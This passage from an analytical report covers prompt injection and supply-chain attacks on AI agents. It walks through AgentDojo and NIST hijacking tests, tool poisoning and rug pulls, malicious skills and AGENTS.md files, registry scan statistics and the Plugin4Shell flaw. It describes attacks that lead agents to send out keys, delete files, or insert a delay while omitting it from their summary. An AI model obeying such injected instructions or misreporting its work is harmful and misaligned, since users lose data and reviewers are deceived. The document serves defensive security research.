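An attack through memory works only if the agent saves the injected text and retrieves it in a later task. Defenders can intervene at either step, but the attack is hard to trace because weeks may pass between them. An injection can also take effect later in the same session. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker could instruct the agent to do nothing until the user requests a task that requires the tools the attack needs.

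The saved text can contain only part of the attack. In another test, Greshake and colleagues used an injection to tell the mock assistant to fetch new instructions from a server before answering each request. The attacker could then change the assistant's behaviour without reaching the user again.

Agents can also pass injections to one another. Greshake and colleagues gave their mock assistant an email telling it to read the user's address book and forward the message to the contacts. Recipients' assistants, if similar, could then forward it again, spreading it like a computer worm. If each affected assistant sends the text to *k* others and a share *p* of them follow it, each produces *k* × *p* new cases on average. With 50 contacts and *p* at 1%, each produces half a new case, and the outbreak dies out. At 4%, each produces two, so the number of new cases doubles each round until the message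 starts reaching the same people again. Lowering the success rate can stop a worm even if some attacks still succeed. The researchers tested only the forwarding step, on an assistant with no access to real systems.

Something similar can happen inside one product. A sub-agent that reads a malicious web page may repeat the page's instructions in its report to the parent agent. The parent never sees the page, and its designers may have set it to trust sub-agents more than the open web.

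### How researchers first measured agent hijacking

Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often. A fair test must also check whether the agent still does its job, because an agent could avoid every attack by refusing every request. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo to measure both how often attacks succeed and how well the agent does its tasks. It gives an agent realistic tools and simulated data in four settings, and pairs ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals.

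| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Combinations | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |
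| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

AgentDojo gives an agent a user's request, such as summarising the day's appointments, and inserts text into the data it will need, telling it to do what the attacker wants. The agent chooses its own tool calls as it works. Afterwards, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see what changed. An earlier test environment, ToolEmu, used a language model both to simulate the tools and to judge the results. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

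AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of combinations of a user task and an attack in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful. The attack success rate is the share of these combinations in which the attacker achieves their goal.

The attack success rate depends on the agent's competence as well as its resistance to injection. In the 2024 results, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. One attacker goal in the travel setting, to book a hotel and email the user's personal details, never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often managed only one of the two. In the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read, attacks succeeded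 92% of the time.

Researchers still use AgentDojo, which has more than 900 combinations according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). But a fixed set of attacks becomes a poor test once developers have seen it. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) showed how misleading the results could be. Its test, described in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, used Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting such attacks in AgentDojo's own results.

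The American team worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to write new attacks using a random sample of the Workspace tasks, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so they were not simply tailored to an email program.

The model and its defences were the same for both figures. The 11% measured how well Claude resisted attacks that its developer could already have known about, while the 81% measured what a few specialists could do after studying the model. Both figures are now out of date. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later competition that produced at least one successful attack on each of 13 newer models.

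The institute also tested attacks with five goals, including some it had added to AgentDojo. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average the attacks succeeded 57% of the time, but the rates differed widely between goals. The attacks often tricked the agent into downloading and running a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

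Models can respond differently to the same input, so the institute repeated each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance than others, or none at all. The 80% figure is more relevant for an attacker who can easily send another email.

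## How tools become a supply chain

Injected text can also come from an agent's own tools, many of which users install in much the same way as any other software.

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as npm, which serves JavaScript. A package has one or more maintainers who release new versions, and it may require further packages by other people. A program's supply chain includes everyone who supplies its code and every system that delivers it. In March 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, a package that lets programs exchange messages, protested against Russia's invasion of Ukraine by releasing versions that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. He did not have to break into anything, because projects that automatically accepted his updates installed the sabotage themselves. A later version only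 left a message file. In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) report finding that version's code in a code editor extension submitted to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, in March 2026.

Tools and skills also reach an agent through publishers, registries, packages, servers and updates, which together make up the tool supply chain. In *SoK*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast an agent, which can add to its tools while it works, with a conventional program, whose developers can list and check its dependencies before release. In their example, an agent booking a business trip reads a blog post about a hotel discount, then downloads and runs a Python library that the post recommends. An agent with a shell and a network connection could do this, unlike one with a fixed set of tools.

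The other difference is that a tool's name, description and output all enter the model's context. A bad tool can therefore be a malicious program, a prompt injection or both. A scanner that looks for malicious code may pass a tool whose only malicious content is instructions written in plain English.

### From publication to update

Almost anyone can publish a tool. OpenAI reviewed each ChatGPT plugin before listing it, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds no such requirement for MCP servers or in the major skill marketplaces. In early 2026, attackers uploaded malicious skills in bulk to one marketplace that accepted submissions from any account more than a week old. Attackers can also take over an established publisher's account and send users a malicious version as a routine update.

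Next, a person or an agent has to find the tool. An attacker can choose a look-alike name that people confuse with a popular tool's, and can use automated accounts to inflate download counts and ratings. Documentation can also point to a name that nobody has registered. Some websites now publish files called llms.txt to help agents read their sites. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a study of 6,214 domains, 120 of which had files naming packages or domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that only reported their own installation. The first report from a Fortune 500 company came in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed.

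Once a tool is available, the model decides when to use it. For skills, Li and colleagues write this decision as a function *r*(*q*, *m*), which is 1 if the model judges the skill relevant to the request *q* based on its name and description *m*, and 0 if not. The skill's publisher writes *m* and can word it to match as many valuable requests as possible. Websites do something similar to rank well in search engines, but there the user at least sees the competing results.

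Installing a tool can do harm before the agent ever calls it, because common package managers let a package run code during installation. Users also give their approval at installation, often for more than they realise. Li and colleagues point out that an installed skill can direct the agent to do anything the agent is able to do, including actions the skill never declared. They cite a demonstration from December 2025 in which researchers built a skill described as a tool for converting GIF images. It downloaded and ran ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. A sandbox limits what the agent can do, but the skill format does not require one.

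The harness puts tool descriptions into the context at the start of a session, but it loads a skill in stages. It loads the skill's name and description first, the main instructions when the model judges the skill relevant, and other files as the model needs them. If the skill includes a script, the model usually sees only the script's output. Because the description loads first, an instruction in it can affect the agent even if the user never needs the skill. A reviewer who reads only the main instructions will miss that instruction.

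When a model calls a tool, the arguments can leak private data, and the result can contain an attacker's instructions even if the tool itself isn't malicious. In an attack called ContextCrush, an attacker planted instructions in a library's documentation on Context7, a service that supplies documentation to agents. When the coding agent Cursor fetched that documentation, the instructions made it copy local files into a GitHub issue. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes the case, citing a paper by Noma Security.

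Finally, the publisher can change a tool after people have approved it, and they may receive the new version without being asked again. Withdrawing a bad tool is harder than updating it, because copies remain on users' machines and on sites that mirrored the listing. In a July 2026 campaign that Li and colleagues describe, the hosting platforms removed the malicious entries within twelve hours of hearing about them, but copies remained in circulation.

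### Invariant Labs' calculator

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's name, description or output. The term comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which used it only for descriptions. The company, which sells security software for agents, tested the attack on Cursor in April 2025.

1. A malicious MCP server offered a tool for adding two numbers. Besides the numbers, the tool took a third parameter, a text field for a side note.
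2. The tool's description contained an instruction to read two files and put their contents in the side note. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, which often include credentials for other services. The other held a private key for logging in to remote computers. The model was also to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic.
3. The user asked for a sum. The model read the files and wrote a call with their contents in the side note.
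4. Cursor asked the user to approve the call. Its dialog named the tool but did not show the full arguments, so the user could not see the key.
5. The harness passed the call to the server, which now had the key.

In a second experiment, Cursor was also connected to a trusted server for sending email. The adding tool's description contained a false claim that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a certain address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone else, it sent the message to the attacker. Cursor never called the adding tool; having the tool's description in its context was enough to redirect the email. Invariant Labs uses the term "shadowing" for attacks in which text from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tool.

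Changing a tool after the user has approved it is called a rug pull, a term borrowed from cryptocurrency fraud. The publisher offers a tool with a harmless description, waits for users to approve it, and then replaces the description. If the new description shadows an email tool, the list of calls will contain only trusted tools. The attacker's address still appears in the email call's arguments, so software that checked recipients could stop the message. Writing that month, Willison saw the findings as another case of the confused deputy.

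Invariant Labs demonstrated each attack but did not measure how often it worked, and the attacks may work less often on newer models. Some of the weaknesses were in ordinary software and have conventional fixes. A harness can show the user a tool's whole description and every argument of a call. It can also pin a tool by storing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the approved description, and refusing to load the tool if the fingerprint changes. Pinning stops a rug pull that changes the description after approval, but it does not help if the first version was already malicious or if the publisher changes only the code.

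### One extra line in postmark-mcp

In September 2025 Koi, a security company, reported what it called the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world. The server, an npm package called postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service.

Postmark had its own MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, as the company later confirmed. A developer copied the code and published it on npm under the same name. Koi counted fifteen versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September, then added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The copied mail could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

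The model wrote a correct call, with the right recipient and text, and the server added the blind copy afterwards. Better resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference, because the model was never deceived. A log of the agent's tool calls would also have looked normal, since it records what the harness sends to a server, not what the server then does. The extra recipient would have been visible in the records of outgoing mail, where Koi told users to look.

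Nobody knows how much mail the developer received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and treated each of those 300 as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. But ThaiCERT puts total downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643, which is little more than one week at Koi's rate. Some of those downloads would also have been of earlier, harmless versions. Koi had a reason to present the threat as large, because it sells a product that screens packages.

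Koi asked the developer for an explanation. He did not reply, but he deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed kept forwarding their mail.

The package would have leaked the same emails from a program with no AI in it, if the developer had used it to send them. Node-ipc's users were exposed in the same way, by trusting a maintainer's next release. Koi nonetheless concluded from the incident that MCP's whole model is broken. Agents did change how people used the package. Koi says that developers connect MCP servers without the checks their employers apply to other suppliers, and that an agent may then call a server hundreds of times without anyone looking at the individual messages.

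### Where a tool runs and what a log can show

Some MCP servers run on the user's computer and others on the publisher's. A local server can usually read whatever the user can, unless a sandbox prevents it, but the user can inspect its code and stay on a version they trust. A hosted server can't directly access the user's disk, only what the agent sends it and any online accounts the user has connected. But the user can't inspect its code, and the publisher can change it at any time.

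Hosting a tool elsewhere does not prevent prompt injection. A hosted server can still return a poisoned description or result. If the agent also has a shell, the model may use it to read local files and send them to the server. The side note in Invariant Labs' test would have worked with a hosted calculator too.

Any scripts in a skill run wherever the agent runs commands. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox through Anthropic's developer interface but can run with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, where isolation is optional.

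| | Local MCP server | Hosted MCP server | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where its code runs | The user's computer | The publisher's computers | Wherever the agent runs commands |
| What its code can reach | The user's files and network, unless a sandbox limits it | What the agent sends, and any accounts the user connects | Whatever the harness allows the agent's commands to reach |
| How it changes | With a new version, sometimes automatically | Whenever the publisher chooses | Usually when someone replaces the files |
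| What the agent's log can show | Each call and its result | Each call and its result | When the skill loads, and what the agent does later |

The last row matters when something goes wrong. Noma argues that an MCP call leaves a clear record of the parameters sent and the response returned, whereas a skill works through the model's reasoning. If an agent deletes a file after loading three skills, the log shows the deletion but not which skill's instructions led to it, or whether any did. The difference is less sharp than Noma suggests, because a poisoned MCP description also works through the model's reasoning, and the harm from postmark-mcp happened after the logged call.

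Skills have some protection against rug pulls, according to Help Net Security's account of the paper, because they are usually static files that a user has to update by hand. An MCP server set to use the "latest" version can fetch new code every time the agent loads it. But Li and colleagues note that approval covers a skill rather than a particular version of its text, so a changed copy keeps the old permission. A skill can also direct the agent to fetch further instructions from a website, and whoever controls that page can change what the skill does without touching its files. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which about one in eight published skills referred to untrusted outside instructions.

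Defences that mark outside text as data do not suit skills either, because a skill consists of instructions that the user installs for the agent to follow. The format has an optional field for listing the tools a skill may use, but does not specify how a harness must use the list. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code takes the list into account when it authorises tool use, while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it. Someone could therefore confirm that a skill's restriction works in Claude Code, then deploy the skill in a program where the restriction has no effect.

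### Ordinary software that carries orders for agents

Attackers can also put instructions for an agent into software that is not one of its tools. In July 2025 someone did this to the Amazon Q extension, which gives developers access to Amazon's coding assistant in Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the incident to an access token with excessive permissions in Amazon's build system. An intruder used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the build system automatically included it in version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a person claiming to be the intruder told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a change on 13 July and received administrator credentials. Amazon released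 version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the code contained a prompt that told the agent that its task was to clean up a system and directed it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A syntax error kept the code from running. Amazon revoked the token, withdrew the version and released a clean one. The extension had more than 964,000 installations in total, but that is not the number of people who had the bad version.

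An intruder who can add code to an extension could write code that deletes files, so the prompt may have added little. OpenAI raised a similar objection to a test in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, saying the attack added little to the existing risk of a compromised library. For the test, NVIDIA's researchers built a malicious library that checked whether it was running inside Codex. If it was, the library wrote a file of instructions that led Codex to insert a five-minute delay into the developer's program and leave the change out of its summary. NVIDIA accepts that an attacker who controls a library can already run code.

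The instructions can make the damage harder to find and undo, even though, as OpenAI says, the attacker gains little immediate power. In NVIDIA's test, the agent wrote the delay into the developer's own code, where it would stay after someone removed the library. The agent also wrote the summary that a reviewer would rely on.

The file in NVIDIA's test was AGENTS.md, a text file that developers put in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work there, for example how to run the project's tests. Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra warn that other project files also influence agents. Some run commands when a developer opens the project, and some connect the agent to servers. They found two settings files that redirected Claude Code's traffic from Anthropic to another company's server, which could then read the user's prompts and source code.

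A developer who copies a stranger's project also copies these files. The security company Check Point found that a settings file could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as it opened a project, and that another file could start a malicious MCP server without a warning. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that both flaws have since been fixed. Even a project without malicious code can be dangerous. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which normal-looking setup steps led an agent to fetch and run a program that was not in the project.

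Maintainers have used this route for protest, as the maintainer of node-ipc did with code. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that jqwik, a package for testing software, began adding to its output an instruction, hidden from human readers, to delete all jqwik tests. The maintainers were protesting AI coding assistants. Hackaday could not tell whether any agent had followed the instruction.

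### A file in the Downloads folder

Instruction files can also come from outside a project. In October 2026, Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious npm package called function-color. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but a website can save a file to that folder without the user clicking anything. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains how the company reproduced the attack.

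1. A web page saves the file. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but not before another program reads a text file.
2. The user later starts Codex in the Downloads folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in folders it trusts, but Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there.
3. Codex reads the file, which resembles a long set of engineering guidelines. Whatever task the user has given it, Codex first changes its own settings and installs the package.
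4. The new settings apply to the whole computer. From then on, every Codex session runs the attacker's command, whichever project the user opens.

Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of the company's attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine.

They then wrote a CLAUDE.md file to test Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. The file described a settings change as a way to connect to a company's internal gateway. In about half of the attempts, Claude made the change, which sent its traffic, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. They could use the token to take over the account. The two percentages can't be used to compare the products because the attacks used different files and had different goals.

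Forever, a company that monitors agents, found that about half of its customers run coding agents in the Downloads folder, though its customers are probably heavier users than most. Its simplest advice, repeated in Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), is to avoid starting an agent there. Forever also recommends checking for unfamiliar instruction files and for servers in an agent's settings that the user did not add.

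OpenAI and Anthropic bear more responsibility than the researchers suggest. The researchers argue that the companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. A model may be unable to tell from the text alone whether the user or a stranger wrote an AGENTS.md file, but the harness can check which folder the file is in. It could ignore instruction files in Downloads and prevent the agent from changing its own settings without the user's approval.

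## What has been found in tool registries, and what vetting catches

People who install a skill or an MCP server from a public registry usually rely on the registry, a scanner or earlier users to catch any problems. During 2026, security companies and academics scanned tens of thousands of skills, and their estimates of the share with problems ranged from less than 0.2% to more than a third. The studies covered different collections at different times, but much of the spread comes from what each one counted as a problem.

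### Counting malicious skills

Much of the early work concerned ClawHub, the skill registry for OpenClaw, a personal agent that became very popular in early 2026. Koi, the company that reported postmark-mcp, examined 2,857 skills there and classed 341 as malicious. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, counted 472. Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier* reports that Antiy CERT, another security team, attributed 1,184 skills to a single campaign called ClawHavoc. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that these skills instructed agents to download and run a program that stole saved passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Many skills are probably included in more than one of the three totals.

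Snyk, a company that sells security tools to developers, scanned 3,984 skills for its ToxicSkills study in February 2026. About 36% had a security flaw, and 13.4% had at least one critical problem, such as malware, a prompt injection or an exposed password. Snyk confirmed only 76 skills, or 1.9%, as malicious. A serious flaw can also be an accident, such as when a publisher forgets to remove a password from a skill.

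Obot reports that Snyk found 1,467 "malicious payloads" as well as the 76 confirmed cases. But 1,467 is 36.8% of the sample, so it is probably the number of skills with any flaw, malicious or not.

Academic studies have also found that vulnerable skills are far more common than malicious ones. Li and colleagues cite a January 2026 study of 42,447 skills, 26.1% of which contained at least one vulnerability. Trent describes a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious. One attacker, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, was responsible for more than half of those.

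Two other companies' figures fall in between. Firmis Labs reported security flaws in 6,943 of 40,059 skills. Straiker classed about 5% of the ClawHub skills it analysed as either overtly malicious or "grey-area dangerous".

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | Any security flaw | 36% |
| January study cited by Li and colleagues | 42,447 skills | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
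| Firmis Labs | 40,059 skills | Security flaws | 17.3% |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | At least one critical problem | 13.4% |
| Koi | 2,857 ClawHub skills | Malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Straiker | ClawHub skills | Malicious or "grey-area dangerous" | About 5% |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | Confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| Later analysis cited by Trent | Nearly 100,000 skills | Confirmed malicious | About 0.16% |

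Both Koi's rate and the one at the bottom of the table count malicious skills, but Koi's is about 75 times higher. Koi scanned a small registry while attackers were flooding it. By April, Tencent could scan more than 50,000 skills on ClawHub. If all 341 malicious skills Koi found had still been there and attackers had added no more, malicious skills would have made up less than 0.7% of the registry. In fact, Tencent found both known malicious samples and stealthier new ones.

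The share of skills that are malicious also differs from a user's risk, which depends on what people install. A hundred malicious skills that nobody downloads do less harm than a single popular one.

### The skills.sh campaign

Vercel, a cloud company, launched the registry skills.sh on 20 January 2026. A Snyk presenter compares it to npm in a talk on Truth in IT. In August, Zenity Labs reported that attackers had copied existing skills there and published the copies under similar names. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* explains that the copies were harmless at first. Once the copies had enough downloads to look established, the attackers added instructions for the agent to gather login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them out.

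One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total. This figure counts every install, so someone who installs a skill on three computers adds three. Li and colleagues note that the campaign also stole credentials from the automated machines that companies use to build software, and these machines may install the same skill repeatedly. Some installs must also have happened before the copies turned malicious. Zenity could not say how many people lost credentials.

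Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that it believes someone reserved for later attacks. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity identified.

A check at publication would have found nothing wrong with these copies, except perhaps their names. Their high install count later made them look safer, shortly before they became dangerous.

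### Ox Security's percentages

In November, Ox Security published figures from a much larger sample of 542,207 open-source components, which it had analysed between July and October. The components came from npm, PyPI (the main registry for Python packages), MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads the component.

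The 22% is a share of flagged servers and could easily be mistaken for a share of all servers. If Ox flagged a fraction *f* of the MCP servers it examined, the share of all servers with the problem is

0.22 × *f*

The share would be 0.22% if Ox flagged one server in a hundred and 2.2% if it flagged one in ten. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report what fraction Ox flagged, so we can't tell from its figures how common poisoned servers are.

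The percentages also do not show that malicious instructions are more common than malicious code. The 16% covers only code that runs at installation or loading. The extra line in postmark-mcp ran later, each time an agent sent an email, so it would fall outside that category. The two categories together cover at most 38% of the flagged servers, so Ox flagged at least 62% for other reasons. The percentages depend on the scanner too, since one with more rules for suspicious text will find more of it.

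Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning. None ran code at installation, which is unsurprising because installing a skill usually means copying a folder of files. Ox also found that 44% contained instructions to send data out.

Ox also reported that about 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own computers, where nobody else can confirm which code is running, and that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. Infosecurity Magazine does not make clear whether these percentages describe all the MCP servers or only the suspicious ones. If the 82% figure holds for malicious servers generally, a check for changes would miss most of them, because there would be no clean version to compare with. However, Ox may have missed earlier versions, and the skills.sh attackers started with harmless copies.

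### AIR's fake skill

In June 2026, the security company AIR tested vetting by publishing its own skill, brand-landingpage, which offered to design a web page for a business after a short interview. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) reconstructed the experiment from AIR's report and the records it left on GitHub.

1. AIR wrote a competent skill that used Stitch, a real design tool from Google. By its own account, preparing the experiment took less than an hour.
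2. The skill told the agent to consult Stitch's online documentation before starting and to set up whatever the documentation required. The link went to a website that AIR controlled, with an address that looked as if it belonged to the product.
3. AIR submitted the skill to a popular collection on GitHub, where it went through a review and got in. The company also advertised it on Instagram.
4. After the skill had passed the checks, AIR changed the page behind the link. Agents that used the skill now read new instructions, although the skill's files were the same as before.

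Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that a fake skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner AIR tried marked it safe, and neither its GitHub stars nor the open-source setting showed that anything was wrong. The skill's new instructions only collected the user's email address.

Hoppe argues that the scanners could not have caught it, because each instruction in the file would also be sensible in an honest skill. A new software kit changes often, for example, so telling an agent to check the latest documentation is good practice. He is right about scanners that read only the submitted files, but a more thorough one could have found that Google didn't own the linked website. It would still have had to approve many skills that link to legitimate sites run by small publishers, any of whom could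 change a page later.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. GitHub's records confirm only that the skill got into the collection. The agents followed a harmless request, but AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published that September, describes the experiment as seizing control of them. The experiment did not test whether the agents would refuse to install malware or copy private keys, and some might have.

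The file was still public when Hoppe wrote in late September. He also recommends that users write their own skills, which avoids the problem for short instructions but loses most of the benefit of a shared registry.

### What scanners can find

A scanner looks for known malicious code, suspicious commands and text that resembles an injection. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes a product, still in testing, that checks each uploaded skill for malicious instructions, attempts to extract data and references to untrusted code. This would catch a skill that openly tells an agent to send out login keys. It would have passed the skills.sh copies on the day they appeared, and could have caught them later only if the registry also scanned every update.

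Some scanners give more than a pass or fail. ClawHub publishes a security report for each skill that lists the severity and confidence level of each finding. In one report from May 2026, the scanner noted that a skill needed an access key for an outside service but classed this as normal for that kind of skill. It flagged a greater concern, which was that the skill presented lessons supposedly learned by other agents as already verified, so a false entry could spread. Users have to understand findings like these to act on them.

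Scanners can also flag legitimate skills. Firmis Labs found that skills for security work triggered its rules disproportionately often, because a tool that audits login keys has to read them, as a thief would. This problem gets worse as malicious skills become rarer. Suppose a scanner detects 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In a registry of 100,000 skills with 157 malicious ones, it would raise about 149 correct alerts and nearly 2,000 false ones. Only about one alert in 14 would be right, and reviewers who see so many errors may start to dismiss the warnings.

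*Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes an August preprint that tested 2,826 malicious skills on two coding agents. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and between 71.6% and 74.0% of the time on Qwen Code. These rates don't measure how common malicious skills are, but they do suggest that users should not count on the model to reject a malicious skill that the scanner missed.

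Some skills are dangerous by accident. Aikido, another security company, found instructions to run a nonexistent package, react-codeshift, in skills across 237 GitHub repositories. A model had apparently invented the name. Aikido registered it before an attacker could. An unused name normally gets a burst of downloads from automated scanners on its first day and none afterwards, but this one kept getting between one and four a day. Aikido attributed these downloads to agents following the skills' instructions. The skills had been copied from the same GitHub collection that accepted AIR's fake skill.

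### Plugin4Shell

Pinning by hash works for whole plugins as well as for tool descriptions. A coding agent's plugin is a package that can bundle skills with settings for MCP servers. It is usually kept in a Git repository, which stores files and their history. Git gives each saved version a 40-character hash. A marketplace can list the hash of the version it reviewed, and the agent should then install only that version.

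In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it called Plugin4Shell in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the reviewed version of a plugin from Git but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make Git supply different files, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. AIR built working demonstrations against all four products.

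The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, either by being its publisher or by taking over someone else's repository. AIR had separately counted 925 skills in use that people had hijacked by taking over their repositories, and put the number of affected agents at 134,000. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that the victim did not have to click anything because Claude Code and Codex updated plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace approved a new version, the agent fetched it and could receive the attacker's files instead.

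*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the missing check can be fixed with one line of code that compares the hash of what arrived with the hash on the list and stops if they differ. The vendors responded in different ways.

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released in June |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix in August |
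| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix when AIR published |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and will not fix it |

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its platform blocks the misleading names that the attack relied on. ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' objection that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. Both points are correct. Someone who installs only plugins hosted on GitHub is protected against the Copilot version of the attack, but that protection comes from the host and would disappear if a plugin moved. AIR adds that a marketplace could accept only hosts that block these names, but this would ban others that the agents officially support. The restriction would not have helped Gemini CLI, which had a different form of the flaw.

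Google has told Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent, which has no such pinning system. Switching avoids the flawed check, but users still need a way to stop a plugin from changing after it has been reviewed.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found that the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 listed nine changes but not the fix, so users who rely on those notes would have missed it. OpenAI's list of changes did mention the fix. The paper also found no entry for the flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many companies use the list to find out-of-date programs, so their usual checks may not have warned them.

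Seventeen months before Plugin4Shell, Invariant Labs showed that a publisher could change an MCP tool after users approved it. AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is therefore true only in a narrow sense. Plugin4Shell was new because it defeated pinning, the safeguard against such changes. Even with the missing check in place, pinning would not have stopped AIR's fake skill, because the skill's own files never changed.

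### Signatures, inventories, directories and publishers

The safeguards cover different weaknesses, and every one has a gap that an attacker can look for.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Known malicious code and suspicious instructions in the files | Instructions that arrive later from a linked page |
| Pinning | Changes to the reviewed files, if the agent checks what it received | A tool that was bad from the start, or code on the publisher's server |
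| Signing | Files that someone altered after the signer approved them | A dishonest signer or a stolen key |
| Component inventory | Which machines have a tool that proves malicious | Tools that an agent loads while it works |
| Curated directory | Crude or bulk submissions | A well-made fake, or a later change |
| Publisher verification | Impostors with similar names | A genuine publisher who turns malicious or loses control of an account |

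A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and that anyone can check. If publishers sign their own plugins, an attacker who steals a publisher's key can sign a malicious version. A swap like the one in Plugin4Shell fails if the marketplace signs the files it reviewed and the agent checks that signature, because the attacker does not have the marketplace's key.

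Registries for ordinary software took years to adopt such protections. npm introduced its current form of signing in 2022 and added provenance records, which show the source code and build system behind a package, in 2023. Many MCP servers are npm packages and can use npm's controls, so SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* goes too far in claiming that the agent ecosystem has none of them. The claim is closer to the truth for skills. A provenance record could have shown anyone who checked that postmark-mcp did not come from Postmark's own code.

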